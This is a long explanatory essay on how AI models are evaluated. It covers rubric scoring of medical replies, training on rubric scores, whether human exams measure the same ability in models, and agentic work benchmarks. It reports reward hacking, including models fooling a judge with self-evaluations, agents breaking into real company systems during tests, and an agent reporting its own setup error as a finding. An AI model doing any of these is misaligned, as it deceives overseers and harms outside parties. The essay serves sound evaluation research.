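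Scoring criteria separately also does little to show whether a reply makes sense as a whole. A reply could meet "advises stopping the drug" in its second paragraph and "explains how to reduce the dose gradually" in its fifth, leaving the patient with contradictory instructions. Checklists can also ignore where advice appears. One reply in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* told the user to call an ambulance only after 2,165 characters, and the checklist gave it the same credit as if it had opened with that advice. OpenAI's length adjustment discourages padding but doesn't distinguish it from useful detail.

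Including more penalties in a checklist helps distinguish between models. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two commercial tests, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models' scores.

The criteria can also be faulty. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional for combining several requirements and 65.4% for being misaligned or too rigid. Those rates are so high that a physician should check a sample before anyone relies on them. But the obstetric scenario that Ismail and colleagues used did have a rigid criterion. It required a reply to call the drug labetalol a *relative* contraindication in asthma, meaning that doctors should weigh its risks against its benefits. All three models called it simply contraindicated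 and got no credit, just as a reply that ignored the asthma would have.

### Training a model on its checklist score

Developers also use checklists to train models. The model writes several replies to a question, a judge scores them against a checklist, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this method is appealing because developers can read what they are rewarding and change it. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises without the improvement it is supposed to represent.

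Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose sharply, but much of the gain was false. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met, the share that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. Typically, GPT-4o-mini had accepted half of a two-part requirement or given credit for something the reply only implied. With a better training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

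Even with the better judge, training made replies worse in ways the checklist omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare the original medical model's replies with those of the version trained with the better judge. The strong models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of the questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained version's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

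*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal and tested whether adding up points was the cause. After training on summed points, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench's specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the general physician criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then varied one thing at a time:

| Training | Specific criteria | General physician criteria |
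|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed points, shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the replies by 42% barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without any change to the criteria. But every trained version in the table did far worse on the general criteria than the untrained model. An AI judge produced all these scores, and the effect varies by subject. In creative and other writing tasks, two judges working without a checklist strongly preferred the model trained on summed points.

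Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. Xia, Xu and Shi found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) that scores for some aspects of quality systematically fall as the total score rises in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly hiding some of the criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its replies to a fixed list.

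Anyone reading a checklist score needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar checklists. If so, the score could have risen for the reasons these experiments found, even if the test questions never leaked. The remedy the experiments suggest is to have experts compare the new model's replies with the old model's without seeing the criteria.

### The case for checklists

Researchers could find these faults because the criteria were written down. Nobody can run the same analysis on an examiner's impression that an essay belongs in band 4. A reader who disagrees with the labetalol criterion can delete it and recalculate the score. With a checklist, the Thai bar examiners would also have had to decide beforehand how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

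Checklist scoring is also fairly easy to repeat. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran OpenAI's comparison between GPT-4.1 and the physicians on 3,000 of the original cases and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost exactly the published 0.709. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three AI judges each agreed with the experts on 93% to 95% of 552 criteria. Marking every criterion "not met" would have given 62% agreement. True agreement may be somewhat lower than 93%, because the experts reconsidered any verdict that at least two of the AI judges disputed.

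Specific criteria seem to help judges as well. Dhole and Agichtein found that several Qwen judges picked the better of two replies more often with criteria written for the question than with general criteria or none. General criteria led to many ties, because good and bad replies both met them. The test was fairly easy, since the bad replies followed criteria meant for other questions.

A tester can keep most of these advantages by publishing the verdict on every criterion along with the total. The reply about sildenafil would then appear as 85% with one critical criterion missed, and a hospital choosing between two models could compare how often each leaves out a warning like that.

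## Testing whether an exam measures the same ability in a model as in a person

Examiners learned what exam marks mean from human candidates. Even when an exam is new, with a sound answer key and careful graders, a model's mark means the same thing only if the exam measures the same ability in the model as in a person. To check this, researchers look at which questions a model gets right, which wrong options it picks, and how its scores on different tests relate.

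### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2023, soon after OpenAI published GPT-4's exam marks, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that professional exams are not a valid way to compare people with models. One of their reasons is that these exams, especially the bar exam, give a lot of weight to subject knowledge and little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standardised way.

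Another premise is that models are unusually good at what exams overweight. Models have read so many old questions that shallow reasoning may be enough to answer new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also needs a premise they don't state in the blog post, that people who pass usually have the skills the exam omits, while a model may not. They conclude that we can learn very little from exam results about how a model will handle a professional's real problems. They credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to bots.

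There is good evidence that models' strengths are uneven. In *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions from the aptitude test that German universities use to select medical students. The test requires no medical knowledge, and its results correlate at about 0.5 with later success in medical studies. Seven of the models took both the text and the visual questions, and their average scores ranged from 61.0% to 68.2%. Two of them, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got about 96% on Japan's medical licensing exam. The eight models averaged 72.5% on text questions, and the seven averaged 55.8% on visual ones, such as recognising a bent tube from another angle. The prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, which may have lowered the scores. Stelling and colleagues didn't give applicants the same questions, so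 the results don't show that the models were worse than people.

The claim about shallow reasoning is harder to assess. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a business-school question that ChatGPT answered incorrectly after small changes. A reader replied that GPT-4 had answered the changed question correctly every time.

The answer also depends on what "the same ability" means. A pocket calculator multiplies 4,817 by 396 as easily as 5 by 6, so it clearly doesn't do arithmetic the way a child does. Its perfect score on a multiplication test still reliably predicts that it will get the next multiplication right. But a child with that score could probably also work out which numbers to multiply in a word problem, and the calculator could not. A difference in method therefore matters most when someone uses a score to infer abilities that the exam didn't test.

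### What a shared ability would predict

Suppose that a single ability determines how both people and models do on an exam, and that models just have more of it. The questions that people find hardest should then be the hardest for models too, and models should tend to choose the same wrong options as people. Test specialists often write the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

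where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If a model's ability is 3 units above the average person's, a question that the average person has a 20% chance of getting right is one the model has an 83% chance of getting right. Chances of 50% and 80% become 95% and 99%. The order of difficulty stays the same, but the differences shrink, which makes the order harder to detect in a strong model's results.

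### Four Spanish exams

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this prediction with Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, which had 839 valid multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with two different prompts. Each of the 12 configurations took the exams once. GPT-5.2 at high effort scored highest, with 94.8%.

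For 828 questions, the researchers had the human results and an answer from every configuration. People got an average of 62.5% right, not counting questions they left blank, and the configurations got 93.2%. The correlation between human and model item facility was 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.45. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions ranked in exactly the same order of difficulty for people and models. The configurations averaged 72% on the tenth of the questions that people found hardest and 100% on the tenth they found easiest, so questions that were hard for people tended to be harder for the models too. But every configuration correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right.

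High scores alone could cause part of this mismatch. Every configuration got 668 of the 828 questions right, so those questions tie for easiest among the models, even though some were much harder than others for people. Only the other 160 provide any information about what is difficult for the models. Limiting the comparison to the 150 questions that some configurations got right and others got wrong doesn't solve the problem. The correlation there was 0.28, but a narrower range of difficulty tends to lower a correlation anyway.

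García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the results that a single shared ability would produce. They used the formula above, gave the models a uniform advantage large enough to match their actual average, and allowed for the ceiling. The simulated correlation averaged 0.63, with a 95% range of 0.59 to 0.66, and none of the 2,000 simulations produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted only 51 questions that were hard for people but that every model configuration answered correctly, compared with the actual 147. No question was answered correctly by at least 80% of people but fewer than half of the configurations. The simulation predicted this too, so it is not evidence of a difference.

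The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 is fairly good evidence that the models' abilities have a different profile, but the expected figure of 0.63 is too high if the simulation treated the 12 configurations as independent. *The MIR 2018 Exam*, a study of an earlier Spanish medical exam, analysed answers from 3,868 physicians, so the standard error for the share of people answering a question correctly is at most 0.8 percentage points. With 12 configurations, the standard error can be about 15 points. The configurations also come from only four underlying models, and half of them use GPT-5.2. Any four people would have gaps in their knowledge, however able they were, so their results would match those of thousands of candidates less closely than the results of 12 independent people would.

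A better control would be to compare small groups of strong human candidates with everyone else. That would require individual answer sheets, but the researchers had only the number of people who chose each option.

Some of the mismatch also comes from how the models took the exams. In nursing and pharmacy, they didn't receive the pictures that went with 24 of the paired questions. The psychology exam, which had no pictures, had the highest correlation of the four, at 0.49. However, faculty agreed with the official answers least often in psychology (88.1%, compared with 97.0% in medicine). A wrong answer key makes a question look hard for both people and models, which can raise the correlation.

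### Comparing wrong answers

The 12 configurations gave 672 wrong answers, and in 63.7% of these they chose the wrong option that was most popular with people. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, while choosing as people do when they get the question wrong would give 64.9%. The difference from the observed 63.7% is well within the margin of error. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that the result shows neither shared misconceptions nor a systematic difference, since some wrong options are more plausible than others.

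Even a large gap between people and a model on one question may have little to do with knowledge of the subject. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that 87% of first-year students got right and GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of its attempts. The researchers attribute the model's errors to a flaw in the translation of the question, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model didn't understand the physics.

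Testers can reduce the ceiling problem by using harder questions or weaker models. Exam developers want such comparisons because they would like to try new questions on models instead of pupils. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can put questions in the right order of difficulty while misjudging how hard they are. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 units for questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models underestimated the difficulty. Smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones.

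### Differential item functioning

A question can look easy for models just because they are better than people at the whole exam. Test specialists therefore compare candidates from different groups who did equally well on the other questions. If their chances of answering a question correctly still differ, the question shows *differential item functioning*. Examiners normally use this method to find questions that are unfair to a particular group, such as a mathematics problem whose difficult English disadvantages second-language speakers.

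Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to a chemistry test with 22 questions, taken by 931 high-school students, and to the mathematical part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers fitted the equation

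log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the candidate's score on the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, students and chatbots with the same score are equally likely to get the question right. A non-zero β₂ means one group has an advantage, and β₃ allows the advantage to change with the score.

The table shows eight of the chemistry questions that stood out.

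| Question | What it requires | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that dissolved salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| 16 | Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to the whole system | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 19 | Working out which substance gains electrons | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| 6 | Interpreting a simplified picture of a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
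| 7 | Interpreting a simplified picture of a solution | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| 15 | Seeing what "the same conditions" implies about gas volumes | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Students and chatbots had similar average scores on the chemistry test, about 71% and 76%, so a high overall score can't explain the differences. The rank correlation between their success rates on all 22 questions, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.04. With so few questions, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

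Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions that were only weakly related to the rest, and the researchers recommend excluding such questions. They also tried an older method, Mantel–Haenszel, which produced more false alarms. For each of the 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published tables show opposite results for which group had the advantage. The raw chemistry scores agree with the equation above, so the labels for the older method are probably reversed.

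Each chatbot received the whole test as a PDF file and returned a list of answers, so some errors may come from misreading the file. Twenty attempts by one chatbot are also much more alike than the answers of 20 students, so the statistical evidence looks stronger than it is.

A flagged question can still be a good one. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 questions from school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words linked to differences between groups of pupils belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Reading diagrams is likewise part of chemistry, so a chemistry exam without diagrams would hide a weakness of these chatbots.

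The method can't detect an advantage that applies equally to every question. If a model had memorised the whole exam, its scores on all the questions would be inflated, and no single question would stand out. The method also needs people and models with similar scores, which are hard to find when a model gets nearly everything right.

### Factor analysis

*Factor analysis* looks at how scores on different tests vary together. It starts with the results of many candidates and tries to explain them by a few underlying abilities, called factors. The basic equation is

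x = Lf + e

where x is a candidate's list of test scores, f is the candidate's level on each factor, L is how much each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever the factors don't explain. If mathematics tests measure a distinct mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other more strongly than with scores on a history quiz.

Models' scores tend to correlate across all subjects. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026), Ryan Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks. A single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it rose with the models' size. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. Similarly, reading scores and running speed would correlate among children aged six to sixteen because both improve with age, so the correlation would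 not be evidence of a single ability behind both.

Kearns then included model size in the analysis and adjusted the scores for their S-shaped rise as models grow. Three main factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, corresponding roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and a feel for meaning, and to keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns attributes the improvement to treating size separately from ability. But an analysis with the same adjusted scores and no term for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustment probably accounts for most of the improvement. Kearns also used the new factors to predict the best models' scores on tasks left out of the analysis. These predictions were better than an existing method's on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

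These results show how models differ from each other, but Kearns had no human scores on the same tasks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes a rough comparison with people. The strongest component in human cognitive tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores, while the strongest component for 19 models on five benchmarks explained 90%. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping text and work to raise their scores on known benchmarks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models are more "generally intelligent" than people. Krakauer also reports a fall to 64% on four benchmarks after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that figure comes from only four models.

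### How often benchmark designers check validity

In their 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles that argued that their tasks were realistic. Only 32.4% compared the models with people, and 35.2% compared the results with those of similar benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52).

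Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, measuring its components separately, and testing for unrelated skills that could affect the score. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for a stricter standard that requires a nomological network, which is a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to things researchers can observe. For legal reasoning, such a theory might predict which questions are hard and which other tests a good legal reasoner should pass.

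### The case for using exams to rank models

The strong correlations between tests are also an argument for exams. If models that do better on one test usually do better on others, an exam can rank models correctly even if it misrepresents how they compare with people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, using 96 model configurations from July 2026.

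Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Their scores correlated almost as strongly with academic test scores as with each other, and the four did not form a separate factor. Academic scores therefore help predict which models will do well on more practical tests, which is a reason to doubt the strongest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

Some of that information reflects only the model's age. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, and almost any test can separate a 2026 model from a 2023 one. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so much of the correlation remained. A single ranking also loses some detail. With the statistical methods that fitted best, several factors predicted scores on the work-related benchmarks slightly better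 than one factor, although another type of method gave the opposite result.

Rankings are least reliable among models with similar scores. In the Spanish study, the six GPT-5.2 configurations got between 787 and 795 of the 839 questions right, and each took the exams only once. Differences that small could easily change in another run. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 715 with the neutral prompt, so the exams could separate it from GPT-5.2, but they couldn't show which GPT-5.2 configuration was best.

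## What an exam score says about doing the job

Even if exams rank models roughly correctly, an employer also needs to know how much work the best ones can finish to an acceptable standard. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving models whole pieces of paid work, and the results vary much more than exam scores.

### What an exam question supplies

An exam question on tenancy law might state that a landlord served a notice on 3 March telling the tenant to leave by 28 March, that the lease requires 28 days' notice, and that the tenant wants to stay. The candidate has to decide whether the notice is valid. A lawyer with the same case may start with a client who is angry about a deposit and mentions the notice only in passing. The lawyer first has to recognize that the notice is the real problem, and has to realize, without being told, that the lease is missing because the client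 left it at home.

The lawyer then has to search the firm's files, put a deadline in the calendar and write to the landlord's agent, who may not reply. The case lasts two months. If the lawyer learns in the third week that the notice arrived earlier than the client remembered, the lawyer has to correct the letters already sent.

The exam therefore leaves out finding the problem, getting missing context, using tools, dealing with other people, working for a long time and recovering from mistakes. Several of these are part of *agentic capability*, the ability to complete a task with many steps, using tools and correcting errors along the way. An *agent* is a model running inside a program that lets it do this, for instance by allowing it to open files and run commands.

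### When every step has to be right

An exam adds up marks, so a candidate who gets 97% of the questions right gets 97%. Many jobs work more like multiplication, because one wrong step can spoil the result. If a job has 50 steps, each has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through without an error is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

A model with a near-perfect exam score would finish about one such job in five. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

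Error correction changes the result a great deal. Let e be the error rate per step, r the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and n the number of steps. If the repairs cause no new errors, the chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 3% and n at 50, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success from 22% to 47%, repairing 80% raises it to 74%, and repairing 90% raises it to 86%. An agent can therefore become far more useful by checking its work, even if it gets no better at individual steps. An exam gives little credit for this skill, since candidates rarely find out during the exam that an answer was wrong.

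Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as emailing the wrong client or breaking into a real company's systems. Agents committed such break-ins during several tests in 2026. If errors on five of the 50 steps can't be repaired and the agent repairs 80% of its errors on the other 45, its chance of success drops from 74% to about 66%.

The 22% also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors often occur together, because an agent that misunderstands the request will get many steps wrong, while one that understands it may get nearly all of them right. If every run were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 97% accuracy per step would mean that 97% of jobs succeed. The 22% is best read as a warning about long tasks, because this calculation can't predict an agent's success rate from its exam score.

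Agents sometimes fail to notice their own errors. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher could also have set the limit too low, but would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

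### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval test replaces exam questions with tasks that professionals have done at work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The professionals who wrote them had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

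The researchers compared seven models with human experts on 220 of the tasks. Another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work, which took more than an hour per comparison. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

This figure is further from equality than it looks, because the model gets credit for ties. If 10% of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good workers each win 45% of the time, so each has a "wins or ties" rate of 55%. At that tie rate, a model with 50% wins or ties would be slightly behind.

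The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which would be a kappa of 0.42 if there were no ties and wins were as common as losses. Many judgments of professional work are therefore partly a matter of taste. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons makes the overall rate steadier, but a different grader could easily reach a different verdict on a single report.

Formatting considerably affected the results. Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting faults. When it was prompted to check its work and inspect its files as rendered images, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious faults fell to 64%, and its win rate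 rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from checking for correctness rather than from better formatting.

Grading layout makes more sense in GDPval than in a bar essay, since a client who pays for slides wants them to be readable. But the score then combines professional judgment with skill at producing files. The comparison was also only partly blind, because graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

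Scores rose quickly. Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons. Newer models also differ in how many turns they take to do the tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns leave fewer chances for mistakes, but the other models may have used some of their extra turns to check their work, so a low count isn't necessarily a sign of reliability.

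GDPval covers two things that exams omit, tools and longer tasks, but leaves out most of the others. The model receives the full context in the request and gets one attempt, with no conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave less context. They also excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so a slightly dull presentation counts the same as a ruinous tax error.

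### Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released a harder test, Agents' Last Exam, built from projects that more than 250 specialists had already completed. Many of the projects had taken days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from tax and law to mould design and brain imaging. The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software installed, and a hidden program usually checks the agent's files against the specialist's. The researchers published only about a tenth of the tasks, to limit how many end up in models' training data.

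In many tasks, the agent earns no marks unless it meets a required condition. For example, a program for a milling machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been. The reported results include both the mean score, which counts partial credit, and the share of tasks with full marks.

The public tasks come in three tiers. The strongest agent overall was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5.

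| Tier | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5, full marks | Codex with GPT-5.5, mean score | Best agent, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.6% |

On the hardest tier, 2.6% is one task out of 38. The zeros there are partly due to the researchers choosing that tier's tasks for being the hardest, just as some medical checklists include only scenarios that models did poorly on. The Full-Spectrum result is more informative because that tier has at least one task from every field. Each run had a five-hour limit, but only 3.8% of runs reached it, so lack of time explains few of the failures.

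Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they interpret as a lack of specialist knowledge. Models get nearly full marks on professional exams, so the missing knowledge seems to be of a kind that exams seldom test, such as which program an engineer would open and what a usable file looks like. For 34% of the public tasks, the main tool is software with a graphical interface, but agents often avoided it and wrote a short script instead.

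Later models have done better, though changes to the task set make the improvement harder to measure. The July result in the table below comes from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). The other results come from two Snorkel AI leaderboards, *Agents' Last Exam* for the original tasks and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, as it stood in late November, for a revised set.

| Model | Set of tasks | Full marks | Mean score |
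|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original, 152 tasks | 24.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original, 152 tasks | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original, 147 tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Original, 147 tasks | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Version 1.1, 122 tasks | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Version 1.1, 122 tasks | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Version 1.1, 122 tasks | 43.4% | 71.6% |
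| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1, 122 tasks | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Astra scored eight points higher on the revised set than on the original, while GPT-5.6 Sol got about the same share of full marks on both. The rise from 24.0% to 45.9% therefore probably overstates progress since June. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is a better estimate because it compares scores on nearly the same tasks.

The two scoring columns also mean different things for an employer. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit on the revised set but completed fewer than half of the tasks. If someone has to find and fix what is wrong with the other tasks, much of the partial credit may be worth little.

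### Freelance projects, office tasks and spreadsheets

The choice of work affects the results even more than the choice of model. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In a later round, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a repost of the announcement, gives Fable 5's result as 16.1%. The agents in the later round also had better supporting software, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

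Scores on office work are several times higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that agents do with Google's office tools. In late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the order of those two could be due to chance.

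Claude Fable 5.1 got 68.6% on APEX-Agents, while its predecessor, Fable 5, got 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The newer version alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Much of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index is visual, and the standard is a professional's finished product. Nobody could have predicted either figure from a law or finance exam, although a high exam score would have made it reasonable to expect some success with legal documents.

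Finance offers a closer comparison. By December 2025, leading models were scoring over 90% on mock papers for the first two levels of the CFA exams. MBABench 2.0, which Snorkel AI lists, has 101 expert-written tasks in which an agent must build a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the CFA study, passed 16 of them (15.8%) when it ran in Codex and eight (7.9%) when it ran in ChatGPT. Unlike an exam score, success at a job like this depends on the software as well as the model, so testers need to name both.

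### Code that passes its tests

In software, a project's automated tests serve as the answer key. They run new code and check that it does what it should, so researchers can score thousands of attempts with little effort. But the project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and documented, and whether it will break something the tests don't cover.

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, but on review none of it was ready to be added to the project as it stood. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task.

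That experiment was small and used a single model. In March 2026 METR published a larger one, in which maintainers of three projects reviewed changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had earlier accepted, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this.

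Human contributors can normally respond to reviewers' comments, but the agents had no chance to. Some of the rejected code might have needed only one round of revision, and newer agents may follow a project's conventions better. Even so, the results mean that a pass rate on automated tests can't be treated as the share of work a team could use. It would be more useful to measure how long a maintainer spends on each change, including changes that are never accepted.

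### Medicine: who asks the questions

Leading models score about 96% on a medical licensing exam they can't have seen. Two medical studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In both, the facts of the case had to come out through an exchange instead of a printed question.

Andrew Bean, who also led the 2025 review of benchmarks, ran the first study with colleagues at the University of Oxford. It was a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

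When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The transcripts show that users often left out important details and sometimes didn't take up a chatbot's correct suggestion, which may explain the gap.

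In the second study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

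The main difference is that in the Oxford trial a member of the public decided what to mention and what to do with the reply, whereas in Microsoft's study the AI system decided what to ask. A simulated case is also probably easier to get information from than a frightened patient who has forgotten the name of a tablet. The Oxford chatbots were models from 2024, so the 34.5% is not a sound estimate for the products people use today. A current model that asked more questions might lose less accuracy when the public uses it.

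Microsoft's study measured a skill that licensing exams don't. An exam supplies the medical test results, but MAI-DxO had to decide which tests it needed, and it did this better than the physicians. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians, since a generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. It also can't show whether patients would understand the diagnosis or act on it. Researchers could find out by repeating the Oxford trial with a system like Microsoft's.

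### Which gaps have closed

Using tools and working for hours were serious obstacles for AI models when GPT-4 took the bar exam, but they are much smaller obstacles now when the task is well specified. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Results on the professional work in GDPval and APEX-Agents are similar.

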